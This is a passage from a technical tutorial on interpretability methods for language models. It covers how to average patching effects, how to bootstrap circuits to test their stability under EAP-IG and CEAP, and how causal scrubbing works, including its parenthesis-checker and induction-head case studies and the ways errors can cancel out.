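Taking absolute values recovers D, whose effects cancel in a signed mean, but not A, B or E, whose effects are diluted by pairs on which the component does little or nothing. Absolute values also make noise look like importance. Suppose a component has no effect, but its gradient estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.7. If the errors are normally distributed, the mean absolute score is about 0.56, which passes the threshold however many pairs the researcher adds, whereas a signed mean would shrink towards zero. The mean of absolute values is safer with exact patching, which has no such estimation error, or as a first filter before exact patching.

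The median is often a sensible choice when a few extreme values might be errors, and Méloux and colleagues suggest trying robust statistics to make circuits more stable. But a statistic that resists outliers also downplays rare mechanisms. The median gives E a score of zero, and would do so even if E mattered on 49% of the pairs.

Switching to the median can change a circuit substantially. Méloux and colleagues obtained their 16-edge greater-than circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by summing EAP-IG scores, which ranks edges in the same order as averaging them. When they used medians, they obtained a 10-edge circuit. Their reported overlaps imply that the two circuits share at most three edges, yet both disagreed with the full model on 20% of inputs. A researcher choosing between the two summaries for this task would therefore need a reason other than the error rate. The choice mattered much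 less for subject-verb agreement, where the 25-edge circuit from sums contained all 21 edges of the circuit from medians.

A percentile score can recover E if the percentile is high enough. The 90th percentile misses E because fewer than 10% of the pairs show any effect. The 98th finds it, but with 100 pairs that score depends on the two or three largest values. If those values come from gradient estimates, large errors can also give high scores to components that have no effect. It is best to use high percentiles to find candidates and then test them on new pairs.

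Separate means for each scheme recover A under scheme 1 and B under scheme 2. Unlike a percentile, they also show which change in the prompt each component responds to. D and E are the same under every scheme, so they need a different split. If D's sign depends on something in the prompt, such as its template, separate averages for the two kinds of prompt would be 0.6 and −0.6. If E responds to one particular name, the average over prompts with that name would be 0.9. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that responded to only one name in IOI. The researcher should choose the split from the prompts rather than the effects, because sorting effects by sign will produce positive and negative groups even from pure noise.

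The choice of weights also matters within a scheme. If one template supplies most of the pairs, a plain average mostly describes that template, while averaging within each template first weights them all equally. *MINAR* similarly averages an edge's scores over the nodes of each input graph and then over graphs, so large graphs don't count for more than small ones. But giving small groups equal weight makes the result depend more on a few examples, which increases its sampling error.

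### What an average supports

A signed mean measures the average effect over a population of pairs. C's score of 0.9 means that if we patched C in every pair, the average logit difference would fall by 0.9. Likewise, patching D in every pair would leave the average unchanged, and patching E would lower it by 0.045. But no single pair shows an effect of 0 for D or 0.045 for E. A's average of 0.4 matches its effect under scheme 3, but not under the other two schemes.

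Effects measured by exact patching also vary a good deal across inputs. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. If the effects were normally distributed, about 2% of pairs would have an effect with the opposite sign to the mean. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so under the same assumption at least 16% of scores would have the opposite sign. Much of that extra variation comes from the approximation, so a wide spread in EAP scores is a reason to run exact patches on some of the pairs before concluding that the model uses different mechanisms.

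The spread is therefore worth reporting beside every average, along with the mean for each scheme. In the invented example, D has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, which distinguishes it from a component that does nothing. E's standard deviation is about 0.2, more than four times its mean, and a histogram of its effects would show the small group of pairs responsible. A and B both have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.33, so only the means for each scheme distinguish them.

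## Measuring how much the result depends on the sample

The standard error measures how much an average patching effect would typically vary if it were computed on other sets of pairs drawn the same way. It is the standard deviation of the effect across pairs, divided by the square root of the number of pairs. With 100 pairs, the standard error would often be about 5% of the mean for the exact effects that Méloux and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small, and more than 10% for the more variable EAP scores.

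An error of 5% is usually harmless in a statement about one edge. But circuit discovery ranks thousands of edges and keeps those above a cutoff, so small errors can change which edges are included in the circuit.

### How ranking amplifies noise

Suppose two edges have true mean effects of 0.050 and 0.048, with standard deviations of half their means, and the circuit has room for only one of them. If a researcher estimates each mean from its own 100 examples, the standard error of the difference is

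$$\sqrt{\frac{0.025^2 + 0.024^2}{100}} \approx 0.0035.$$

The true difference of 0.002 is 0.58 standard errors. If the errors are normally distributed, the weaker edge will rank above the stronger one in about 28% of samples. If the standard deviations were as large as the means, this would rise to 39%. With the original standard deviations and 1,000 examples for each edge, it would fall to about 3%.

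Researchers usually score all edges on the same examples, which often makes the ranking more reliable. If the two effects have a correlation of 0.9 across examples, most of the variation cancels in the difference, and 100 shared examples give the wrong order about 3% of the time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends the same kind of pairing for comparing whole circuits. But if the edges tend to matter on different examples, as they might if they belong to alternative mechanisms, the correlation is negative and sharing examples makes the ranking less reliable. With a correlation of −0.5, the order is wrong 32% of the time.

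Asiaee also gives confidence intervals for average effects. For a score between 0 and 1 and a number of examples n fixed in advance, the simplest 95% interval extends

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

on either side of the average. A margin of 0.05 therefore takes 738 examples. If a researcher scans all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small and wants every interval to be correct at once, one option is to divide the 0.05 by the number of edges, which raises the requirement to 2,816 examples. That is affordable with a fast method, but a margin of 0.05 is far too wide to separate 0.050 from 0.048. A margin of 0.001 for just one edge would take nearly two million examples.

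This formula is so demanding because it ignores how much the scores vary. Asiaee therefore also uses intervals that narrow when the observed variance is small. In a test of five IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, each restored 96–97% of the clean behaviour on average. After 2,000 examples, the margin was about 0.070 with intervals that ignore the variance and 0.005 with those that use it. Both kinds of interval in this test remain valid if the researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops early, which the formula above does not allow for.

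These methods need scores with a limited range, so Asiaee sets any recovery below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. This can change the estimated average. For example, a component that restores 60% of the behaviour on half the pairs and pushes the output equally far in the wrong direction on the rest would average 0.3 instead of 0.

### Bootstrapping a circuit

Confidence intervals for individual edges don't show how stable the whole circuit is, because edges compete for places and have to connect to each other. The bootstrap, a standard statistical method, gets around this by repeating the entire analysis on resampled data:

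1. Take the original n pairs and draw n of them at random with replacement, keeping each clean input with its counterfactual. Some pairs will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
2. Run the whole discovery procedure on the new dataset with the same settings, including the scoring, averaging, ranking and selection of edges.
3. Repeat this many times. A hundred resamples give a hundred circuits.
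4. Calculate the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits (4,950 pairs for a hundred circuits), and report the mean and the spread.

With EAP-IG and counterfactual activations, measuring how much the result depends on the sample takes little more compute than a single run. Each pair's edge scores don't depend on the other pairs, so the researcher can store them once and repeat only the averaging and selection. With mean ablation, the replacement activations also depend on the sample, so the researcher has to recalculate the scores.

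When two circuits of equal size partly overlap, their Jaccard index is lower than the share of edges they have in common. If each has 20 edges and they share 19, the index is 19/21, or 0.90. If they share 17, it is 17/23, or 0.74. In general, circuits with an index of J share 2J/(1 + J) of their edges, so an index of 0.56 means that they share about 72%.

Researchers should resample the unit their claim generalizes over. If 1,000 pairs come from five templates filled with different names, resampling pairs estimates how much the circuit would change with new names in the same templates. It doesn't estimate how much the circuit would change with new templates, and that change could be large because different templates can activate different circuits. Estimating it requires resampling whole templates, and five are too few for a good estimate.

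### How stable are EAP-IG circuits?

Méloux and colleagues applied the bootstrap to EAP-IG on the three standard tasks, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They also measured how much the circuits changed when they generated fresh datasets or paraphrased the prompts. These are the mean Jaccard indices they reported:

| Task and model | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
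| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
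| **Mean** | **0.561** | **0.790** | **0.799** |

GPT-2 small's EAP-IG circuit for subject-verb agreement has only one edge, so its perfect scores are less impressive than they look. Without that row, the bootstrap mean falls to 0.50. The paraphrase mean covers only the first five rows, where the means are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for fresh datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the data sample. The low bootstrap scores support this, but fresh datasets gave much more stable circuits. This is odd because two resamples of one dataset should produce averages that differ about as much as those from two new datasets of the same size and source. The datasets may therefore have differed. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap runs but on only 15% with fresh datasets, a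 bigger gap than resampling is likely to cause. For this task, Méloux and colleagues used an existing dataset from Hanna and colleagues and a prompt generator from Wang and colleagues, so the two sets of results may come from different kinds of prompts.

For the same model and task, the bootstrap Jaccard index also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.33 around its mean of 0.39, so some pairs of circuits must have been much more alike than others. In GPT-2 small, the distribution appeared to have several peaks. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the procedure may settle on one of several distinct circuits, each fairly stable. A histogram of the Jaccard indices would show this pattern, whereas readers who saw only the mean might assume that all the circuits differ by a moderate amount.

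The selection step may add to the instability. Méloux and colleagues start with the 30 highest-scoring edges and add more, up to 2,000, until some path connects the input to the output. A small change in one score can complete or break a path, so the search may stop at a quite different number of edges.

### Changes in the sample and changes in the settings

Circuits can differ even more when researchers change their settings. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations of EAP and its variants on the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each circuit with the median circuit of the set. The median circuit came from dataset means and had 28 edges. The 10-edge circuit from median scores and counterfactual activations shared only three edges with it, out of 35 across the two circuits, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. The difference in size explains part of this low score, since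 a 10-edge circuit entirely inside the larger one would still score only 0.36.

Varying several settings at once in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, so the circuits were built from broadly the same small set of edges. But even the most common edge appeared in only 91.5% of the circuits.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) compared the influence of the sample with that of the settings, using the IOI task in GPT-2 small. It varied the scoring method, replacement activations, evaluation metric, size rule, prompt variant and prompt sample, and 7,561 combinations each produced a usable circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. This rate was only 0.09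 percentage points lower when the two combinations shared a prompt sample, but 14 percentage points lower when they shared an evaluation metric.

This suggests that collecting more prompts would do little to reconcile the results of two researchers who use different settings. The median Jaccard index between circuits was 0.04, although their sizes ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, so many pairs could not have had a high index. The sample may still affect the circuit, because Mahale fixed the sample while everything else varied, and a coarse statement about layers can stay the same when many edges change.

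Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting every circuit with its mean Jaccard index from a bootstrap and the variation in its error. They also recommend justifying the settings, testing alternatives, and adding moderate noise to the embeddings as a stress test. They tentatively suggest a threshold for calling a circuit stable, which is a mean Jaccard index of at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. For circuits of 20 edges, this allows a typical difference of two edges but not three. Of the eight bootstrap results in the table, only the one for the one-edge circuit meets this threshold.

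A single threshold makes studies easier to compare, but it doesn't suit every claim. One attention head may appear in every resample even though the rest of the circuit changes. For a claim about that head alone, the inclusion frequency of each edge is more informative than the mean Jaccard index. The same runs provide these frequencies, and researchers can also use them to choose which edges to keep by vote across resamples.

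### Conductance-based EAP

Better scores might make circuits more stable without more data. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher introduce conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which changes how EAP-IG weights its gradients. Both methods move from the counterfactual input to the clean input in K equal steps. Let $a^k$ be one coordinate of an edge's activation after k steps, and let $g_k$ be the gradient of the output measure with respect to that coordinate. The scores are

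$$\text{EAP-IG:}\quad \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP:}\quad \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} (a^{k+1} - a^k)\, g_k.$$

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, as if the activation changed by the same amount at each step. But a network is nonlinear, so an activation may barely change during one step and change a lot during the next. CEAP weights each gradient by how much the activation changes during that step.

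An example adapted from their proof shows why this matters. Over three steps, edge 1's activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1. The largest rise has no effect on the output, so the edge's total effect is 2/3. Edge 2's activation rises by 1 at each step with a gradient of 1/3, so its total effect is 1. EAP-IG multiplies edge 1's total rise of 5/3 by its average gradient of 2/3 to get a score of 10/9, and so wrongly ranks it above edge 2, which scores 1. CEAP gives both edges their true effects, 2/3 and 1.

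Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP's scores have a property they call additive order preservation, which EAP-IG's scores lack. When the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always gives the larger absolute score to the branch whose patching changes the output more. This is relevant to transformers because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs. But later layers transform that sum nonlinearly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of edges across a whole model.

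The stability test drew four subsamples of 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, covering IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than, with about 10,000 examples each. It ran CEAP and EAP-IG on every subsample in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, and analysed each template separately. CEAP's circuits overlapped across subsamples more than EAP-IG's or about the same, as measured by the mean Jaccard index. They also matched the full model's behaviour about as well as EAP-IG's, though not consistently better, so any gain in stability did not come from choosing irrelevant edges.

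The evidence that CEAP reduces sampling variation comes from these experiments, not from the theorem. The theorem's order preservation concerns whether scores are correct for a given input, and a method can be wrong in the same way on every sample. Each mean comes from only six comparisons between four circuits, and because the experiments kept templates separate, they don't show that CEAP makes circuits more stable when templates vary. Still, CEAP takes about as much compute as EAP-IG, so it is a reasonable choice when circuits keep changing between samples.

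### What more data can fix

Adding pairs reduces sampling error. To check whether sampling error explains an unstable circuit, a researcher can repeat the bootstrap with, for example, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 pairs from the same source. If the Jaccard index rises towards 1, the original sample was too small. If two edges have scores so close that even 10,000 pairs aren't enough to rank them reliably, it makes more sense to report both than to choose one by chance.

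Méloux and colleagues distinguish this kind of noise from non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations meet the same criteria equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network small enough to search completely. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. XOR has only four possible inputs, so more data would not reveal which circuit is right. The number of perfect circuits in a language model could be very different, but more prompts would not guarantee a unique one there either.

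A circuit can also be stable without being unique, because a procedure may pick the same one of several valid circuits every time. In GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's one-edge circuit for subject-verb agreement had a bootstrap Jaccard index of 1. A variant of EAP-IG that blends activations instead of input embeddings found a 21-edge circuit that did not include this edge. The one-edge circuit disagreed with the full model on 6% of inputs, and the 21-edge circuit on 5%.

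More data can't separate a mixture of mechanisms either. Suppose that, in the invented example with components A to E, a researcher has 100 pairs from each of the three schemes and keeps components with a mean effect of at least 0.5. A has a pooled mean of 0.4 and a standard error of 0.019, so it is more than five standard errors below the threshold. Practically every bootstrap resample will exclude A, B, D and E and return the circuit {C}, with a Jaccard index of 1. Adding pairs will only make A's exclusion more certain, even though A has an effect of 0.8 on every pair from scheme 1. Running the bootstrap within each scheme would give {A, C} for scheme 1 and {B, C} for scheme 2, and both would be as stable as the pooled result.

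A badly chosen contrast can produce even more misleading precision. If the contrast doesn't change a component's activation, the component's measured effect has a mean and standard error of zero in every resample, however much the model depends on that component.

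## Causal scrubbing: resampling everything a hypothesis allows

A circuit is a list of parts that doesn't specify what each part computes. Two researchers could agree on every head in an IOI circuit and still disagree about what information each head passes on. Causal scrubbing tests claims about this information. The researcher specifies what each component is supposed to carry, and an algorithm replaces activations throughout the network with ones from other inputs that should carry the same information. If the claim is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

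Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022), which Redwood also published online as *Causal Scrubbing*. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits it with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation. The algorithm uses the hypothesis to derive a separate rule for choosing counterfactual inputs at each connection, rather than applying one corruption scheme to the whole network. The final score averages over random draws from all these rules at once.

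### Two graphs and a correspondence

The researcher starts with a dataset D and a function f that assigns a number to every input. Usually f is the model's loss, so each input includes its correct label. The aim is to explain the average of f over D, for example why the model has a low loss on these inputs. A hypothesis h = (G, I, c) has three parts:

- G is a computational graph of the model. Researchers may rewrite it in any convenient form, such as by splitting one head's output into two terms, as long as it still gives the same f for every input in D.
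- I is the interpretation, a simpler graph whose nodes compute things people can understand, such as whether a number is greater than 3.
- c is the correspondence, which matches each node of I to a different node of G. Wherever I has an edge between two nodes, G must have an edge between their counterparts.

Nodes of G without a counterpart in I are unimportant under the hypothesis. The correspondence only pairs nodes, so the researcher doesn't need to know how an activation encodes "true" or "false". This also makes the test weaker, because it checks whether inputs with the same value at a node of I are interchangeable at the matching node of G, not how the model represents that value.

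In the example that Chan and colleagues use, each input consists of three numbers and a label. Under the hypothesis, activation A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second is, and D represents whether at least one of them is. Another activation, C, also feeds into D but is unimportant, as is the third number. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have the label "true". The hypothesis allows some swaps between them but not others:

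| Activation | Interpreted value on (5, 6, 7) | Interpreted value on (8, 0, 4) | Swap allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | true | yes |
| B | true | false | no |
| C | none | none | yes |
| D | true | true | yes |

The hypothesis allows replacing D with its value on (8, 0, 4), even though B is false on that input, because D is true whenever A or B is true. It rules out replacing B while D still requires B's value on (5, 6, 7).

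### How the algorithm draws inputs

In an ordinary run, a single input feeds the whole network. To give different parts different inputs, Chan and colleagues expand G into a tree with a separate copy of the input for every path to the output. If one head feeds two later heads, the tree contains two copies of that head, which can run on different inputs. A researcher can then test whether the head matters to one later head but not the other.

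The algorithm doesn't need to build this tree explicitly. It works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input from D. The loss will use this input's label.
2. Look at each node that feeds into the current node. If I contains the matching connection, draw a new input that gives the interpreted node the same value as the reference input does. Repeat this step for that node, with the new input as its reference.
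3. If I doesn't contain the connection, run the feeding node on a random input from D. All unimportant nodes that feed into the same node share one random input.
4. On reaching the inputs, compute the activations forwards and calculate the loss.

The shared draw in step 3 keeps the score from depending on the arbitrary choice of whether to represent an attention layer as one node or as eight separate heads.

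Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7). For D, the algorithm draws an input on which at least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3, such as (8, 0, 4). This becomes the reference for A and B. For A, the algorithm then draws an input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (4, 1, 9), and for B, one whose second number is not greater than 3, such as (2, 3, 5). Under the hypothesis, A depends only on the first number, so A keeps the 4 and takes its other numbers from a random input, say (1, 7, 2), which means it runs on (4, 7, 2). B keeps the 3 and might run on (9, 3, 6), while C runs on an unrelated input. If the hypothesis is right, A still signals "true", B signals "false" and D signals "true", which matches the label of (5, 6, 7), the only property of the reference input that the resampling preserves.

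Averaging f over many such runs gives the scrubbed expectation, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{scrubbed}}(h, D)$, which researchers compare with the model's ordinary average, $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$.

The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation. Ten layers with two nodes each, all connected to the next layer, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths. The dataset must also contain suitable inputs. Redwood Research points out that ordinary web text probably has only one passage with a particular person's name at three particular positions, so a hypothesis that allowed swaps only between such passages would go untested. The basic algorithm also requires exact matches, which makes it awkward for continuous quantities. For example, an activation that represents a proportion of 0.50 can't replace one that represents 0.51.

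### Loss recovered

To express the result as a percentage, researchers compare the scrubbed loss with the losses of the full model and a baseline:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%.$$

In the first case study below, the model's loss is 0.0003, and randomly shuffling the labels raises it to 4.30. A hypothesis with a scrubbed loss of 0.52 therefore recovers 3.78/4.30, or 88%. The score can be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't the share of the model that the hypothesis explains.

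A high score is also easy to get with a vague hypothesis. If the hypothesis's graph *I* has a single node that stands for the whole model and outputs the right answer, the algorithm makes no swaps inside the network. For a model that is nearly always right, this hypothesis scores about 100% without explaining anything. More specific hypotheses allow more swaps and usually score lower, so the percentage is most useful for comparing similarly detailed hypotheses. *Interpretability science*, an essay on statistical testing, recommends running the same test on many alternative hypotheses to see how unusual a score is.

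Redwood Research compares averages because the fact to be explained is usually an average. Matching the model's whole distribution of outputs would also require explaining its random noise. For example, the outputs of an untrained network with random weights vary from input to input, and reproducing that variation might take the entire network, even though the network does nothing of interest.

### The case for resampling

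The right replacement for an activation depends on what we mean by "this component doesn't matter". Redwood Research means that later components don't need the particular value that goes with the current input, though they may depend on the output staying within its usual range. Drawing the activation from a random input tests this claim, because it preserves the activation's usual distribution and breaks only its link to the current input. Replacing the output with enormous numbers would test the stronger claim that the model never uses the output, and nearly every component would fail that test.

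Zero and mean ablation also change the distribution. Two of Redwood Research's three objections to them are that the replacement may be a value the model never produces and that it may change the score by accident. For example, a model that predicts prices might happen to predict higher ones whenever an irrelevant activation is at its mean. Mean ablation would then make the model look better on data where it usually guesses too low, and worse on data where it usually guesses too high.

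The last objection is that a constant value may activate a backup component. Suppose a model has learned to use component M3 whenever M2 outputs zero. If M2's mean output is also zero, mean ablation activates M3, performance barely changes and M2 looks irrelevant. Under resampling, M2 outputs a plausible but wrong value, so M3 stays inactive and performance drops.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which validates its circuits with mean ablation, answers these objections. It argues that unnatural activations should hurt a circuit much more often than they help it, and should matter only if the circuit depends on the ablated parts, and that accidental effects should make the scores noisier and lower on average. To guard against backups, the researchers ablate the circuit itself and check that performance collapses. This is a reasonable defence of mean ablation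 as a conservative check, though they accept that it doesn't fully rule out the backup problem. They also report that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, and that even one of its two requirements was much harder to meet than mean ablation.

Part of that difficulty may come from the false information that resampling inserts, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Spoofing is a nuisance when measuring a component's importance. But if the claim is that a component carries no relevant information, harm from spoofing is evidence against the claim, because a later component must have used the false information.

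### The parenthesis checker

Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model has three layers with two heads each and is 99.99% accurate on the random strings used in the study. A balanced string has equally many opening and closing parentheses (the count test) and, read from the right, never has more opening than closing ones (the nesting test). Earlier analysis by hand suggested that heads 1.0 and 2.0 (layer and head, both counted from zero) carry the result of the count test, and that head 2.1 carries the result of the nesting test.

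| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 test for equal counts, head 2.1 tests the nesting | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| As above, but 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Also specifies where 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
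| Instead specifies where 2.1 gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Specifies both | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Adding the check for an opening parenthesis raised the score from 88% to 93%, so the simpler hypothesis was wrong about what two of the heads compute. But a researcher who had tested only that hypothesis would have had little reason to suspect a mistake. The two hypotheses differ only on strings with equal counts that start with ")". In general, causal scrubbing barely penalises a hypothesis that names the wrong feature if that feature is highly correlated with the right one in the dataset.

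Scores can also stay high when an important claim is missing. In the more specific hypotheses, heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their count from head 0.0. When the researchers instead treated head 0.0 as unimportant on these paths, the score fell only from 88% to 84%. The drop was larger than sampling error, but the claim about head 0.0 accounted for little of the 88%.

The baseline also inflates these percentages. Only 26% of the strings are balanced, and a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.573. The formula counts this as 87% recovered, more than the 72% for the full hypothesis. Redwood's researchers acknowledged that the scrubbed model did worse than such a program but argued that the explanation was still meaningful because the model is very confident. Scrubbing leaves it confident when it is wrong, and the loss penalizes confident errors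 heavily. Accuracy partly supports their argument, since the scrubbed model was right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time.

An early hypothesis about head 2.1 treated its input at each position of the string as a separate test result and recovered 77%. The researchers then split the input at each position into several terms and drew these from different strings, which raised the score to 84%. A more specific hypothesis allows more swaps, so it should not have scored higher. The likely explanation is that some strings carried signs of imbalance that the hypothesis did not account for, and mixing terms from different strings diluted them.

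Drawing positively correlated terms independently reduces the variance of their sum. For example, if two terms are always equal, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, their sum has a variance of 4, but drawing them independently lowers it to 2. When large values of the sum cause errors, a hypothesis that ignores the correlation will score better than one that includes it. The researchers did not accept the 84% as genuine, because the same hypothesis also allowed them to draw the terms together, which gave 77%.

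### Induction heads

The second case study used a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. Two heads in the second layer perform induction, which means that when a token appears again, they predict the token that followed it before. For example, the model splits "Dursley" into " D", "urs" and "ley". If a text has already mentioned a Dursley, these heads should predict "ley" after a new "Durs".

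An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions, and it copies values from the positions that match best. In the standard account of induction, a head in the first layer copies each token's identity to the next position, where it becomes part of the key. The query from the second "urs" therefore matches the key at the first "ley", which follows the first "urs". Queries and values come directly from the token embeddings.

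*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested this account on next-token predictions for which induction is often useful. The model's loss was 0.160, and replacing the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on other text raised it to 0.213. The percentages below are shares of this 0.053 increase. They are not comparable with those for the parenthesis checker, where the baseline was the loss with shuffled labels.

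| Hypothesis about the first layer | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. All heads contribute, but only through attention that doesn't depend on the current text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. The previous-token head and three heads that attend to repeated tokens work normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
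| 4. For queries, those three heads act as if they attended only to the current token; otherwise as in 2 | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. As 4, plus a rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account looks far better when we test its parts separately. Scrubbing only the inputs to the values recovers 90%, because the queries and keys remain intact, but scrubbing all three at once recovers 35%. A researcher who patched one path at a time and averaged the results would have missed how badly the complete explanation performs, so the whole hypothesis is worth testing at once even if each part passes its own test.

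Hypothesis 3 had the highest score, but the researchers kept going because it left four heads alone without explaining what they do. Hypothesis 4 scored five percentage points lower but included a definite claim about three of those heads. Hypothesis 5 regained some of those points by treating certain cases separately, such as tokens that follow "a", "an" or a quotation mark.

These experiments simplified the full recursion by taking all the replaced parts for each example from a single second text, which stayed the same across experiments. Reusing this text reduces noise when comparing hypotheses, but tests fewer combinations than independent draws would. The percentages also depended on which predictions were included, and were lower when all tokens were included.

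Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, wrote in the comments on the original post that he was confused about what such percentages mean. He suggested judging explanations by what they enable people to do, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. He later commented that the method's main contribution was negative results, which helped persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability. Other researchers have had more success on toy models. One commenter found that an existing explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic held up quite well.

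### When errors cancel

Causal scrubbing averages the loss over inputs, so improvements on some inputs can hide damage on others. Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, looked for such cases in small programs whose workings they knew. The method passed their first test, which used a program that added four digits in a fixed order. They tried all 24 orders as hypotheses. Orders equivalent to the true one had a loss of about zero, and the loss rose as a hypothesis got more of the intermediate sums wrong.

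In the next example, the inputs are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the right answer is the XOR of the two bits (0, 1, 1 and 0, respectively). The model always returns the first bit, so it is right on 00 and 10 and wrong on 01 and 11, for a mean absolute error of 0.50. The false hypothesis is that the model returns the second bit. Scrubbing keeps the second bit and redraws the first, which makes the model's answer random. Its expected error rises from 0 to 0.5 on two inputs and falls from 1 to 0.5 on the other two. The measured scrubbed error was 0.51, which differs from 0.50 only through sampling noise.

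Scheurer and colleagues count this as 100% loss recovered. Strictly, the percentage is undefined, because random labels also give an error of 0.50 and the denominator is zero. Their other example avoids this problem. The inputs are lists of numbers, the last of which is either +1 or −1, and the right answer is their sum. The model adds everything up correctly but then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter. Redrawing it has three possible results:

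| Last number | Share of runs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| +1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
| unchanged | 50% | 2 |
| −1 becomes +1 | 25% | 4 |

The scrubbed model's average error is 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.0, the same as the original model's. Random labels give 6.0, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%. With squared errors, the average would instead rise from 4 to 6, and the scrubbed model would look worse than the original.

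Both models have room for improvement, which Scheurer and colleagues think makes cancellation more likely. The parenthesis checker's loss is only 0.0003, though, and a loss can't fall below zero, so improvements could hide very little damage. The language model's loss on the induction examples is 0.160, about three times the 0.053 gap that the hypotheses are supposed to explain. Cancellation could therefore matter a good deal there, although we can't tell from the published percentages whether it did.

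Averaging can also hide a component that a hypothesis leaves out. In the invented IOI example, if resampling has the same effects as patching, leaving out D would not change the average score because D's effects cancel. Leaving out E would lower the average by only 0.045 because E matters on few inputs. If the gap between the model and the baseline were 3, a hypothesis without E would recover 98.5% of it.

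The heads in GPT-2 small that make the correct name less likely in IOI are a real example of this. Redwood Research notes that such heads may stop a rule of thumb from applying where it doesn't fit. On inputs where the rule does fit, they only hurt performance, so a hypothesis that omits them can score too well, and the gain can offset the loss from omitting other components.

A false hypothesis can supply information that the model lacks. Suppose a model is asked for a bit that it can't compute. In easy rounds it scores 2 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. In hard rounds it scores 10 or −20, and saying "I don't know" always scores 0. Its best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and decline in hard ones, for an average of 0.25 if the two are equally common. A false hypothesis might claim that the model guesses in easy rounds but gives the correct answer in hard ones. In a hard round,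 scrubbing then samples inputs with the same interpreted answer. Half of these are easy rounds in which the model guessed the bit that is correct in the hard round, so the scrubbed model scores 10 half the time. Its average over all rounds rises to about 2.6. The interpretation graph contains the right answers, and they reach the model through the choice of inputs.

### One prediction, and how to get more

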